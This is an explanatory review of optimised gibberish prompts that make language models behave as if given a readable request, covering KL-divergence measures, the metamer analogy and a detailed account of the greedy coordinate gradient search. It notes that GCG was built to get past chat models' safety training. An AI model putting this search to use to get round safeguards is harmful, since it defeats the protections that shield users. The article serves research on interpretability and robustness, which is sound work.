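# Unnatural optimised prompts as probes of what language models treat as equivalent

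## What it means for a model to treat two prompts as the same

An unnatural prompt is a string of text that people cannot read as a sentence but that makes a language model respond almost as it does to an ordinary request. Researchers find such strings by computer search and hope to use them to learn which differences between inputs a model ignores. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) started from the request "Describe the star formation process." and arrived at "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, gives a similar range of answers to both.

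A charitable reader might make out "production of stars" in the fragments, but the verb is missing and nothing shows what the writer wants. The researchers also showed GPT-4, a more capable model from OpenAI, 100 of Vicuna's answers and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them. GPT-4 proposed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which most people would accept as a fair paraphrase. Yet on the paper's measure of distance, the paraphrase is 16.3 from the original request and the garbled string is only 4.4 from it.

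Saying that a model treats two prompts as the same is shorthand for a comparison that the experimenter makes, because the model processes only one prompt at a time. The experimenter runs both prompts, chooses a quantity to compare, and decides how close the results must be to count as the same.

### From tokens to output distributions

Language models process text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of "un", "der" and "stand", which a model can combine into longer or rarer words. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^45 different ten-token strings. Hardly any of these are sentences, so a search can draw on an enormous amount of unreadable text.

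The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned in training. A series of layers then updates these vectors. The hidden state at a token position is the vector for that position after a given layer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes it as a summary of the token and its context. In the transformers behind most current language models, the hidden state at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so only the last position's hidden state can depend on the whole prompt.

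The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from h, the last layer's hidden state at that position. The score for token y is the inner product of h with a vector that belongs to y. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) writes this as softmax(W · norm(h)), where norm rescales the hidden state and W stacks the vectors for all the tokens. To produce more than one token, the model appends the chosen token and repeats the process. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The probabilities of all possible continuations make up the prompt's output distribution.

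KL divergence measures how far one such distribution is from another. Suppose only two continuations are possible, "yes" and "no". One prompt gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.51 and 0.49. For each continuation, take the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, weight it by the first prompt's probability, and add up:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.51) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.49) ≈ 0.51 − 0.16 = 0.35 nats.

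The result is zero only if the distributions are identical. It also depends on the order: starting from the second prompt gives 0.49.

Nobody can compute this sum over every possible text, so Melamed and colleagues estimate it. They have the model write answers to the readable request, take the log-probability of each answer under that request, subtract its log-probability under the garbled string, and average the differences. A distance of 4.4 nats means that a typical answer to the request is about 80 times less probable under the garbled string. For GPT-4's paraphrase, the factor is about 12 million. These factors accumulate over a whole answer, so the difference per token is much smaller. In a hundred-token answer, 4.4 nats is 0.044 nats per token on average, which lowers each token's probability by about 4 per cent.

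KL divergence reflects differences in phrasing as well as substance. A question and a command on the same topic may call for different opening words, so part of the paraphrase's 16.3 may come only from phrasing. The comparison was also uneven, because the search was designed to reduce KL divergence while GPT-4 had to guess the request from the answers. The figures therefore show that the garbled string is close to the request in its effect on Vicuna's wording, but not whether it is closer in meaning than the paraphrase.

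### Four standards of sameness

An invariance is a change of input that leaves a stated quantity in the model unchanged, within a stated tolerance. If f(x) is the quantity for prompt x, the change from x to x′ is an invariance when the distance between f(x) and f(x′) is at most the tolerance ε. The quantity has to be stated because any two prompts agree in some respect. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token, so requiring exact equality there would leave nothing to study. But a large enough ε would make all prompts count as the same.

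The literature on unnatural prompts uses at least four quantities, often under the same vocabulary of equivalence.

One standard counts two prompts as the same if they have the same most likely continuation. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, kept a garbled prompt only if it produced exactly the same continuation as the original when the model took the most probable token at each step. Given a line that introduces a film critic's verdict, Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, writes "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." It writes the same sentence after "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat? embry" and an opening quotation mark. This standard is strict about the output text, but it ignores everything about the probabilities except which token ranks highest at each step.

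In the star example, two prompts count as the same if their output distributions are close, which researchers call functional equivalence. Prompts can share a most likely continuation without meeting this standard. In the yes/no case, both prompts make "yes" the most likely continuation, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.51, but their output distributions are 0.35 nats apart, and anyone who samples answers repeatedly will notice the difference. Prompts with close distributions can also have different most likely continuations. If one prompt gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, their distributions are less than a thousandth of a nat apart, but the most likely continuation is "yes" for the first and "no" for the second.

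A stricter-sounding standard requires the two prompts to produce close hidden states at some layer. We can judge closeness by the distance between the vectors, or by whether a simple classifier can sort the hidden states into two groups. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used a classifier in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, and it separated garbled prompts from readable ones with high accuracy although the outputs were similar.

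If every match had to be exact, meeting a stricter one of these standards would guarantee meeting the looser ones. Two prompts with equal hidden states at every position after some layer give the same next-token probabilities, and therefore the same top choice. When matches only need to be approximate, a close match under one standard doesn't guarantee a close match under another, because a later layer can magnify a small difference or cancel a large one.

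Under the remaining standard, two prompts are the same if the model gives the same answers to later questions after either one. To test this, the experimenter gives the model the readable or the garbled text, adds an ordinary question about it, and marks the answer. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, found that garbling the text cut Vicuna-7B's accuracy from 0.96 to 0.86 on questions about invented facts, but from 0.63 to 0.20 on simple arithmetic problems. Whether two prompts count as the same therefore depends on the question. This fits how the model works. The next token depends only on the last hidden state, but when more text follows, the new positions draw on what the model holds for every earlier position. Differences between the prompts that had no effect on the next token can then affect later answers.

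None of the graded standards has an agreed threshold. Researchers instead set one using a reference distance, such as the distance between a prompt and its paraphrase or between two random inputs.

### Metamers

The idea of learning about a system from inputs it fails to distinguish comes from the study of colour vision. A full physical description of a light gives its energy at every wavelength, but the eye retains very little of this information. Most people have three types of cone cell, and each type's response is in effect a weighted sum of the light's energy across a broad band of wavelengths. Two lights with quite different spectra look identical whenever all three sums match, which is why a mixture of red and green light can match a pure yellow. Such lights are called metamers, a term for physically different inputs that produce the same response at a chosen stage of a system. *Foveated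 metamers of the early visual system* traces the observation to Isaac Newton, and the word in its perceptual sense to a 1919 chapter by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald.

Metameric matches alone revealed how many quantities the eye retains. Thomas Young had explained colour mixing by supposing that the retina has three kinds of light-sensitive cell. *Deriving the cone fundamentals* recounts how James Clerk Maxwell then had observers adjust the strength of three coloured lights until the mixture matched a constant daylight, and used their settings to work out how the eye encodes colour. Direct physiological evidence for the three cone types came later, more than a century after Young's theory.

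Unnatural prompts hold the same promise, but Maxwell could rely on colour matching being linear. If you add the same light to both sides of a match, the two sides still match, so a modest set of measurements predicts all the others. Language models are far from linear, so one matched pair of prompts predicts little about the next. Even in colour vision, matching shows only which lights look identical, not how different two non-matching lights will look.

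Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks that recognise images and speech. They ran a natural image or sound through a network and recorded the activations (the counterpart of hidden states) at one stage. They then fed in white noise and used gradient descent to adjust the noise, keeping the network fixed, to bring its activations at that stage closer to the recorded ones. Because these networks pass information in one direction only, a good match at one stage carries through to every later stage, including the final decision, though activations at earlier stages can still differ.

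The team accepted a metamer only if the network assigned it to the same class as the original and its activations matched the original's much better than those of randomly paired natural examples match each other. The activations had to meet this standard on three separate measures.

People then tried to recognise the metamers. They chose among 16 object categories for each image, and picked the middle word of each two-second speech clip from a list of 793. They could recognise metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the originals. Recognition fell at deeper stages and came close to chance at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. The networks still classified these images correctly. The pattern held for ten image networks and two speech networks, and also for networks trained without category labels.

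If the networks shared human invariances, people should have recognised the metamers from every stage. They did not, which is good evidence that networks of this kind have different invariances. The search alone does not seem to explain the result, since changing the optimisation method altered the metamers' appearance somewhat but recognition stayed poor. Training the networks to withstand small adversarial changes to their inputs improved recognition more, but never closed the gap. Another finding bears directly on garbled prompts: the metamers that people could recognise tended to be the ones that other networks could recognise too. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network and not required by the task.

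The parallel with prompts is imperfect. Gradient descent can adjust pixels slightly because they vary continuously, but tokens are discrete, so a search has to swap one for another. More importantly, Feather and colleagues match activations inside the network, which makes the output match too, whereas Melamed and colleagues match only the output. The star string is therefore at best a metamer of the model's final stage, since its construction does not require activations at earlier stages to match.

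Researchers have since applied the method to other kinds of network, but the definition of a metamer still varies. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines the metamers of a graph as all graphs whose internal representation is approximately equal to its own. If an input has d dimensions and small changes in only r independent directions affect the representation, the paper counts d − r remaining directions in which small changes have almost no effect. Studies of human vision also use different standards. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) points out that some require people to put two images in the same category, while others require the images to look alike.

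### Too sensitive and too invariant

A system can be right to ignore differences, as when a speech recogniser ignores who is speaking. It fails when it ignores a difference that matters. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this failure with the much better-known adversarial example, in which the network is too sensitive and a tiny change to a picture flips its answer, although people still see the same object. A network is too invariant when its response doesn't change even though the picture has changed so much that people would name a different object.

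To produce different images with exactly the same class probabilities, the researchers built an image classifier that can also run in reverse. Its last layer holds as many numbers as the image itself, but the classifier's decision uses only a small share of them, the class scores. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. The classifier's error rate on a standard test was 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent for VGG19, a widely used network. A gradient-based version of the attack also worked on an ordinary network, though the scores matched only approximately. The paper blames the usual training objective, which rewards the right label but not the use of every relevant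 feature, so a network can ignore the other features if one is enough.

Making a model less sensitive to small changes can make it more likely to miss changes that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the extreme example of a classifier that assigns every input the same label. Small changes never alter its output, but it is useless. Their more realistic example is a classifier of handwritten digits that first turns every grey pixel black or white. Slight changes of shade then have no effect, but an image that people read as a one and another that they read as a four can become identical. In their experiments on digits, networks trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable than networks without that training to attacks that change the digit people see but not the network's output.

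The star string only partly fits this scheme. It belongs on the invariance side, since the text is drastically different but the output is nearly the same. But excessive invariance, by definition, also requires people to judge the new text differently from the original, and most people who saw the garbled string would have no judgment of it.

Some years earlier, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) had found a related failure in text models that score how similar two texts are in meaning. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, they searched for unrelated texts that these models would score as similar, which they call semantic collisions. For the question "How can I slowly lose weight?", they found a fifteen-word string that begins "sustain fitness recover bru become bolst". A version of the RoBERTa language model that they had fine-tuned on pairs of questions gave an 80.5 per cent probability that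 the two were paraphrases. Collisions on this task scored 0.98 on average, compared with 0.90 for genuine paraphrases.

It is debatable whether that string is really unrelated to losing weight. The researchers barred the question's own content words and at least 500 others that the model scored as most similar to it, but the string still contains "fitness" and "crunch". A collision also meets a weaker standard of sameness than a garbled prompt does, because it has to reproduce only a single number rather than a whole distribution over answers. The effect was also partly specific to the model. In a test on sentences from news articles, 64.5 per cent of the most aggressive collisions for one BERT model (an older relative of RoBERTa) also worked on a second BERT that differed only in the random seed used in training, but none worked on RoBERTa.

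Explanations of the newer garbled prompts differ. Duan and colleagues hold that these strings carry meaning, which models recover by filtering out noise and inferring the sense from the remaining words. Rakotonirina and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the last token and a few loosely related keywords, and consider many of the other tokens filler. The hidden-state comparisons by Melamed and colleagues support another view, that a model can reach nearly the same output from a readable and a garbled prompt through different internal processing.

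## How the unnatural prompts are found

Researchers find unnatural prompts by optimisation. They define a loss, a number that falls as the model's behaviour on a string approaches some target. A program then changes the string, while the model stays fixed, until the loss is low. The result is usually gibberish, even though the loss doesn't reward it, because most of these losses contain no term for readability and hardly any of the available strings are sentences.

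### Why gradient descent fails on tokens

Gradient descent is the standard way to lower a loss. It computes the gradient, which is how quickly the loss would change as each input number changes, and then moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Feather and colleagues could adjust images and sounds this way, but tokens are discrete, so a prompt can't move from "star" to "soil" in small steps.

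Embeddings, unlike tokens, vary continuously, so researchers can run gradient descent on them. The result is a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that need not be the embeddings of any tokens. Melamed and colleagues computed soft prompts for Pythia-1.4B, and the more sampled answers they used, the closer the output distribution came to that of the original prompt. But a soft prompt isn't text, so users can't type it into a chat window or give it to a model whose embeddings are a different size.

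Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* why it is not enough to round each vector to the nearest token embedding. Rounding only at the end makes the prompt much less effective. Rounding after every step can stop the search, because it undoes any step too short to bring a vector closer to another token than to its current one. Their method, PEZ, keeps the unrounded vectors throughout. At each step it rounds a copy, computes the gradient at that copy, and applies the gradient to the unrounded vectors, so small steps can add up until a different token is nearest.

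The nearest tokens are also a poor guide to what a soft prompt does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million parameters, on five classification tasks. They added a penalty that pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of an arbitrary text, and tried 62 texts. On four of the five tasks, the nearest tokens matched the chosen text with an average overlap score of at least 94 per cent, while accuracy fell by 2 per cent or less. A soft prompt that sorts film reviews into positive and negative could therefore have the definition of a different task as its nearest tokens.

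### Greedy coordinate gradient

Most work on unnatural prompts uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which keeps the prompt made of real tokens at every step. Ideally, each step would test every swap of a single token and keep the best one, but for a ten-token prompt and Vicuna's vocabulary, that would take about 320,000 runs of the model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG, uses the gradient to pick a few hundred swaps worth trying.

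To get a gradient for tokens, GCG writes each token as a one-hot vector. With Vicuna's vocabulary, this is a list of 32,000 numbers, all zero except for a one in the token's own place. Multiplying this vector by the matrix of all embeddings gives the token's embedding, just as a table look-up would. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) points out that the multiplication has a derivative, whereas the look-up does not. The program can therefore compute the slope of the loss, meaning how the loss would respond if the entry for any other token rose slightly above zero. This slope is well defined even though no real prompt contains such a blend of tokens. One forward pass, which runs the model on the prompt, and one backward pass give the slope for every vocabulary token at every position.

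These numbers provide an estimate of what each swap would do. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position. If a token with embedding e_new replaces one with embedding e_old, the loss changes by approximately

(e_new − e_old) · g.

*Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) states the estimate in this form. It is a first-order approximation, so it treats the loss as changing at a constant rate from the old embedding to the new one. The gradient table lists e_new · g for each token. Leaving out e_old · g doesn't affect the ranking at a given position, because that term is the same for every candidate there.

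The search then repeats five operations:

1. Run the model on the current prompt and compute the gradient.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Build B candidate prompts, each of which differs from the current one by a single token. Choose the position and the shortlisted token at random.
4. Run the model on all B candidates and compute the exact loss of each.
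5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new prompt.

"Coordinate" means that the method changes one position at a time, and "greedy" means that it takes the best candidate without looking further ahead. In Melamed and colleagues' pseudocode, the best candidate replaces the current prompt even if its loss is higher.

A toy example shows why the exact check matters. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the prompt has one token, and the loss for an embedding (x, y) is (x − 3)² + (y − 1)². The current token, A, has the embedding (1, 0), where the loss is 5 and the gradient is (−4, −2). Two other tokens could replace it.

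| Token | Embedding | Difference from A | Estimated change | Exact loss | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | – | – | 5 | – |
| B | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | −6 | 1 | −4 |
| C | (6, 1) | (5, 1) | −22 | 9 | +4 |

The estimate puts C far ahead of B and predicts a loss of −17 for C, although this loss can never be negative. The slope at A is accurate only near A, and C is so far away that it lies past the bottom of the valley, where the straight line keeps falling but the loss rises again. The program then computes the exact losses, 1 for B and 9 for C, and moves to B. With a shortlist of one, it would have tested only C and made the prompt worse.

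Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the loss has a far more complicated shape, but the problem is the same. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, but swapping one token for another is a large change. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) gives this as the reason for checking every candidate.

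Cardoso and colleagues tested how well the gradient estimate predicts which token swaps help. They used GCG on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature, a direction in the model's hidden states. When they drew swaps from shortlists of 1,024 tokens, a better gradient rank hardly raised the chance of an improvement, though the biggest improvements came disproportionately from the top of the ranking. They also drew candidates from the model's own predictions of likely tokens. Many of these helped even though the gradient ranked them near the bottom, where most tokens were punctuation and formatting. GCG may therefore overlook good prompts, at least for this kind of target.

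The method grew out of attacks on text classifiers. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used one-hot gradients to estimate which single-letter changes would fool a classifier of news stories, and chose each change by that estimate. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's 100th birthday changed the classifier's label from "World", with 57 per cent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95 per cent. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) extended the idea to short strings of tokens that mislead a model on many inputs at once, and searched among the k top-ranked candidates for each position. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) adapted that search to write prompts. They took one position at a time, ran the model on each of the k most promising replacements, and kept the best. With the string "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally"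 after each film review, RoBERTa could tell positive reviews from negative ones with 91 per cent accuracy, without further training. GCG instead draws its candidates from all positions at once.

GCG's inventors used it to get past the safety training of chat models, but it can optimise a prompt for any differentiable loss. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), for example, runs it for 3,000 steps to find text that matches a given picture. GCG needs gradients, so it only works on models whose weights are available. Researchers who want to study a closed model have to find the string on an open one first.

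### Four targets for the search

The loss determines which kind of sameness a prompt achieves. The simplest choice is the probability of one continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues take a target text with tokens t₁ to t_m and look for the n-token prompt p₁ to p_n that minimises

−log P(t₁, …, t_m | p₁, …, p_n).

Their target is the text the model wrote after a readable passage from Wikipedia, but the search does not use the passage. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, use no readable prompt. They took sentences from encyclopedia articles, news headlines and emails, and searched for a string that would make the model produce each one. A string that begins "Azchts !ardedrouazy wal Wikipedia" makes Vicuna-7B write that Marouane Chamakh is a former professional footballer who played as a forward.

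This loss depends only on the probability of the target text, so the readable and the garbled prompt may differ in which other texts they make likely and in how the model continues after the target ends. A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the target is the most likely continuation at every step, so Rakotonirina and colleagues had to check that separately.

Melamed and colleagues aim at the whole output distribution. For n sampled answers d₁ to d_n to the readable prompt p*, usually 100 of them, their estimate of its distance from a garbled prompt p is

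KL(p* ‖ p) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p)].

The first logarithm in the brackets doesn't depend on p. It has the same value for every garbled string, so removing it cannot change which string is best. Nor can dividing by n. What remains is the loss

−Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | p).

Minimising the estimated KL divergence is therefore the same as maximum likelihood, which means finding the prompt that makes the sampled answers most probable. So the search can run on answers whose original prompt is unknown. The original prompt is needed only to calculate the KL divergence itself.

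This loss constrains a range of answers instead of one, but it is asymmetric because all the samples come from the readable prompt. Suppose that a garbled string sends the model off topic half the time and otherwise reproduces the original distribution. Each of the original answers then has half its former probability, and the distance is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A small distance therefore means that the original answers are still likely, but the garbled string may sometimes produce answers that the original prompt never would.

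Melamed and colleagues chose KL divergence partly because it limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two prompts give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, the inequality is informative only when the divergence is below 2 nats. The star string's divergence is 4.4 nats, so the inequality gives no useful limit for it.

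Duan and colleagues start from the idea that a garbled string should preserve the original text well enough for a model to restore it. If S is the original text, x the garbled one and t an instruction such as a request to translate x into natural language, they look for the x that maximises

Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t).

The outer sum runs over the models M used in the search, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. These models divide text into tokens differently, so they cannot share a gradient. The search therefore uses each model's own gradient to choose token swaps, then converts the resulting candidates back to plain text. Both models score all the candidates, and the search keeps the best one.

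The restoration loss measures only how well the model recovers the original wording when asked to translate the string. Duan and colleagues therefore had to test separately whether models could answer questions about the garbled texts.

The remaining target lies inside the model. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, kept the GCG search and replaced the loss with the squared distance between two sets of hidden states:

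Σ_ℓ Σ_j ‖a_ℓj(x, s) − t_ℓj‖².

Here x is an ordinary question, s is the string the search appends to it, and a_ℓj is the resulting hidden state after layer ℓ at position j. The sum covers four layers and a few positions between the question and the answer, where the chat format always inserts the same tokens. The targets t_ℓj are the hidden states the model produces when the experimenter adds a steering vector, a fixed vector that pushes the model towards some behaviour. To make models answer in German, Akar built the vector from the average difference between hidden states on German and English examples.

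This loss constrains the hidden states only at the chosen layers and positions, and it does not constrain the output. Akar's targets come from an intervention in the model rather than from a readable prompt, so the string is not optimised to match any sentence. If the targets were the hidden states from a readable prompt, the method would closely resemble the metamer search by Feather and colleagues.

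Akar also compared two losses using the same search. On Gemma-2-2B, matching hidden states led to German answers for 86.7 per cent of 30 English questions, while maximising the probability of a fixed German opening sentence did so for only 36.7 per cent. The gap was smaller on Qwen3-1.7B (96.7 against 83.3 per cent). Akar tried only one opening sentence, and a better one might have narrowed the gap further.

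### Length, starting text and readability

GCG swaps tokens but never adds or removes any, so the researcher has to fix the length of the prompt in advance. Longer prompts make a target easier to reach. When Cherepanova and Zou went from 20 tokens to 30, the share of Wikipedia sentences they could elicit word for word from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model rose from 40 to 67 per cent. But the search has to fill every slot, even if the target needs fewer tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues used ten tokens because fewer were usually not enough and more only added useless ones. When Wen and colleagues searched for prompts for an image generator, lengthening the prompts beyond about 16 tokens kept lowering the loss but did not improve the pictures.

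The starting text also matters. Cherepanova and Zou began with a row of exclamation marks, and Akar with a row of x's. Duan and colleagues shuffled the words of the original text and inserted exclamation marks, so their search had the original vocabulary from the start.

Melamed and colleagues compared two starting points for the search on 100 requests to Vicuna-7B. A cold start uses arbitrary tokens, and a warm start uses a readable prompt that GPT-4 suggested after seeing the sampled answers. The warm start gave the closer match for 90 per cent of the requests. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", GPT-4 suggested "Explain the events of the first ever atomic bombing in Hiroshima in 1945", which was 28.3 nats from the original request. The search reduced this to 4.4 nats, and the result still contained "first ever atomic" and "iroshima". The cold start reached 7.5 nats with a string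 that included the Spanish for "when", "nuclear" and part of a Russian word for "used". For a request about the meaning of a saying, GPT-4's suggestion was within 1.2 nats, and the warm-started search returned it unchanged, so the optimised prompt was an ordinary English question.

Chance also affects the result, because the candidates are random. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on Gemma 2 2B several times from the same starting text, and the runs often ended with quite different scores. Starting from text the model had written did better than starting from random tokens in 62 per cent of cases.

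Researchers who want readable results can add a penalty for improbable text. The loss for sampled answers, averaged over the n samples, becomes

−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | p) − γ log P(p),

where P(p) is the probability that the model gives to the prompt itself, and a larger γ puts more weight on readability. (Melamed and colleagues print the last term with a plus sign, which would reward improbable strings, but their description matches the minus.) With the penalty, their prompts contained fewer strange tokens but matched the original less well: on 70 per cent of the requests, the search without it came closer. Cardoso and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their own target. Heavier penalties weakened the feature's response, and people did not find the resulting strings noticeably easier to interpret.

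A blunter method is to forbid some tokens. Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 of Vicuna's 32,000 tokens, keeping only those that occurred in a collection of English text. The special characters disappeared, but the match was about as good as before. A close match evidently doesn't require the foreign scripts and odd symbols found in many garbled prompts.

### Settings and costs

The length of the search varies widely between studies. The last column of the table gives the number of candidates per step multiplied by the number of steps.

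| Study | Tokens in the string | Candidates per step | Steps (at most) | Candidates tested (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | 10 | 256 | 50 | 12,800 |
| Akar | 20 | 512 | 250 | 128,000 |
| Cherepanova and Zou | 20 | 256 | 1,000 | 256,000 |

Even the shortest of these searches takes a lot of computing time. Rakotonirina and colleagues shortlist 256 tokens at each of ten positions, which gives 2,560 possible swaps, and test a tenth of them at each step. For Pythia-1.4B, the searches took about 600 hours on Nvidia A30 graphics processors (GPUs) and yielded 2,473 prompts, or roughly a quarter of an hour of GPU time per prompt kept, including the time spent on failures. For Pythia-6.9B, the model behind their main results, they kept 208 prompts. They settled for this small set because searches on larger models take so long, so the number is not a success rate.

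The evidence also depends on how failed searches are handled. Rakotonirina and colleagues discarded every case in which 50 steps did not produce the exact target continuation, so their collection contains only continuations that a short search could reach. To exclude memorised text, they had also removed passages that the model continued much as Wikipedia does. Melamed and colleagues report all 100 of their requests, including those where the search failed by a wide margin. For the prompt "I started eating healthier.", the best string from any version of their search was still 17.7 nats away.

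## The view that models find meaning in text people cannot read

One explanation for the close matches is that a garbled string carries the same meaning as the readable request, in a form that models can use but people can't. Two universities have presented the research in roughly this way. NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* says the strings may carry hidden features that models can understand and use for learning and reasoning. GW Engineering's *Prompts to Large Language Models Have Evil Twins* (2025) notes that some strings work on very different models and suggests that these models may therefore share a higher-level representation of prompts.

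The idea has a precedent in image recognition. The phrase "not bugs but features" in the title of Duan and colleagues' paper echoes a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues on adversarial examples. They argued that the tiny changes that fool a classifier often exploit real patterns in the training images, which help to predict the right label although people don't notice them. By analogy, a garbled string would work because the model has learned something real about text that people have not. If so, a model should be able to answer new questions about the string and learn from it in training, as well as give the answers it was optimised to produce.

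### A closer match than a paraphrase

The first evidence comes from the distances between output distributions. *PROPANE* (Melamed, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the evil-twins paper, drew the 100 requests to Vicuna-7B at random from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chat models. For each request, GPT-4 suggested five prompts, and the researchers picked one at random as the warm start for the search. The table gives some of the results, with distances from the original request in nats.

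| Original request | GPT-4's suggestion | Distance of suggestion | Distance after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest an interesting book to read. | Can you suggest an inspiring book for starting up a business? | 27.4 | 2.5 |
| (A request for an opinion on the trouble AI might bring) | What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI? | 14.0 | 4.3 |
| Give 5 examples of common family values. | Can you share examples of widely accepted family values? | 9.0 | 2.2 |
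| Compare and contrast active listening and regular listening. | What is the difference between active and regular listening? | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Design a product to help people manage their time. | Describe a time management app that uses machine learning algorithms. | 32.9 | 11.6 |

For 92 of the 100 requests, the search produced a prompt closer to the original than GPT-4's suggestion was. The second row illustrates what impresses supporters of the meaning view. GPT-4's question about AI is a reasonable paraphrase, while the optimised string begins "True Hay jy problem которы vil". Anyone asked which means the same as the original request would choose GPT-4's question, yet Vicuna's answers to the original are far more probable given the string. If a prompt's meaning to a model is just what the model does with it, the string is the better translation.

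But parts of the strings are readable. GPT-4 wrongly guessed that the request for a book was about starting a business. The search removed the reference to business and produced a string containing "suggest an interesting" and "book". The word "interesting" is in the original request but not in GPT-4's guess, so the search recovered it from the answers alone. GPT-4 also left out the number of family values, and the optimised string contains "Five examples" and "common". In these cases, much of the improvement seems to come from restoring the original wording, which people can read.

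The results also depend heavily on the readable starting text. When the search began from arbitrary tokens, it beat GPT-4's suggestion on only 54 per cent of the requests. It did especially badly on a request to explain the saying "I see not the waves but the hand of God". GPT-4's suggestion repeated the saying and came within 1.2 nats, while the search from arbitrary tokens stopped at 36.8 nats. An answer to this request has to discuss that particular saying, and the search didn't find a substitute for it.

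Some of the similarity may also come from text that the search did not change. Melamed and colleagues kept Vicuna's chat template, a fixed wrapper that marks the enclosed text as a user's message, around every prompt. The template probably makes a helpful answer more likely whatever the string contains.

### What a distance of four nats allows

As with the star string, this distance is small per token but adds up over a whole answer. At 4 nats, a typical answer to the readable request is about 55 times (e⁴) less probable under the garbled string than under the request itself, so anyone who can see the probabilities can usually tell the two prompts apart.

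The difference need not be spread evenly, however, and this is one reason why a faithful paraphrase can score badly. Suppose that the answers to one request open with "Sure" 90 per cent of the time, the answers to another do so 1 per cent of the time, and everything after the opening is the same. The opening alone then contributes

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 4.05 − 0.23 = 3.82 nats.

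So polite phrasing can add nearly as much distance to a paraphrase as a successful garbled string has in total. The request about listening also suggests that such details matter. Most people would treat two of GPT-4's paraphrases of it as the same question, but the one that asked for the difference between active and regular listening was 5.3 nats away, and "In what ways does active listening differ from regular listening?" was 11.1 nats away. The search can fit a string to Vicuna's usual phrasing because it uses the model's probabilities, which a writer of paraphrases can't see.

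The distance can also be low when the model sometimes fails to understand the string, so it can't alone establish that Vicuna usually understands it. One request asked Vicuna to describe how the colour blue relates to nature. GPT-4's paraphrase was 8.7 nats from the request, and the optimised string was only 4.2. But Melamed and colleagues print two answers to the string, and one begins "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you are asking." Such replies hardly affect the distance, because it is calculated using only answers to the readable request. For the book request, both answers to the garbled string recommend *The Alchemist*, as does one of the two answers to the original.

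### Was the contest with GPT-4 fair?

The comparison between GPT-4 and the search was uneven because GPT-4 had to guess, while the search could measure its progress. Using one of GPT-4's five suggestions at random made it more uneven. For the question about atomic weapons, the main search started from the suggestion about Hiroshima, which was 28.3 nats away. Melamed and colleagues drew other suggestions for variants of the search, including "Describe the first instance when atomic weapons were used", which was only 6.3 nats away.

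The original request is always a readable prompt at distance zero, so the experiment can't show that Vicuna responds better to gibberish than to English. To show that the garbled string is closer to the original than paraphrases in general are, the researchers would have had to compare it with the best of many readable paraphrases, chosen by the same measure, which they did not do.

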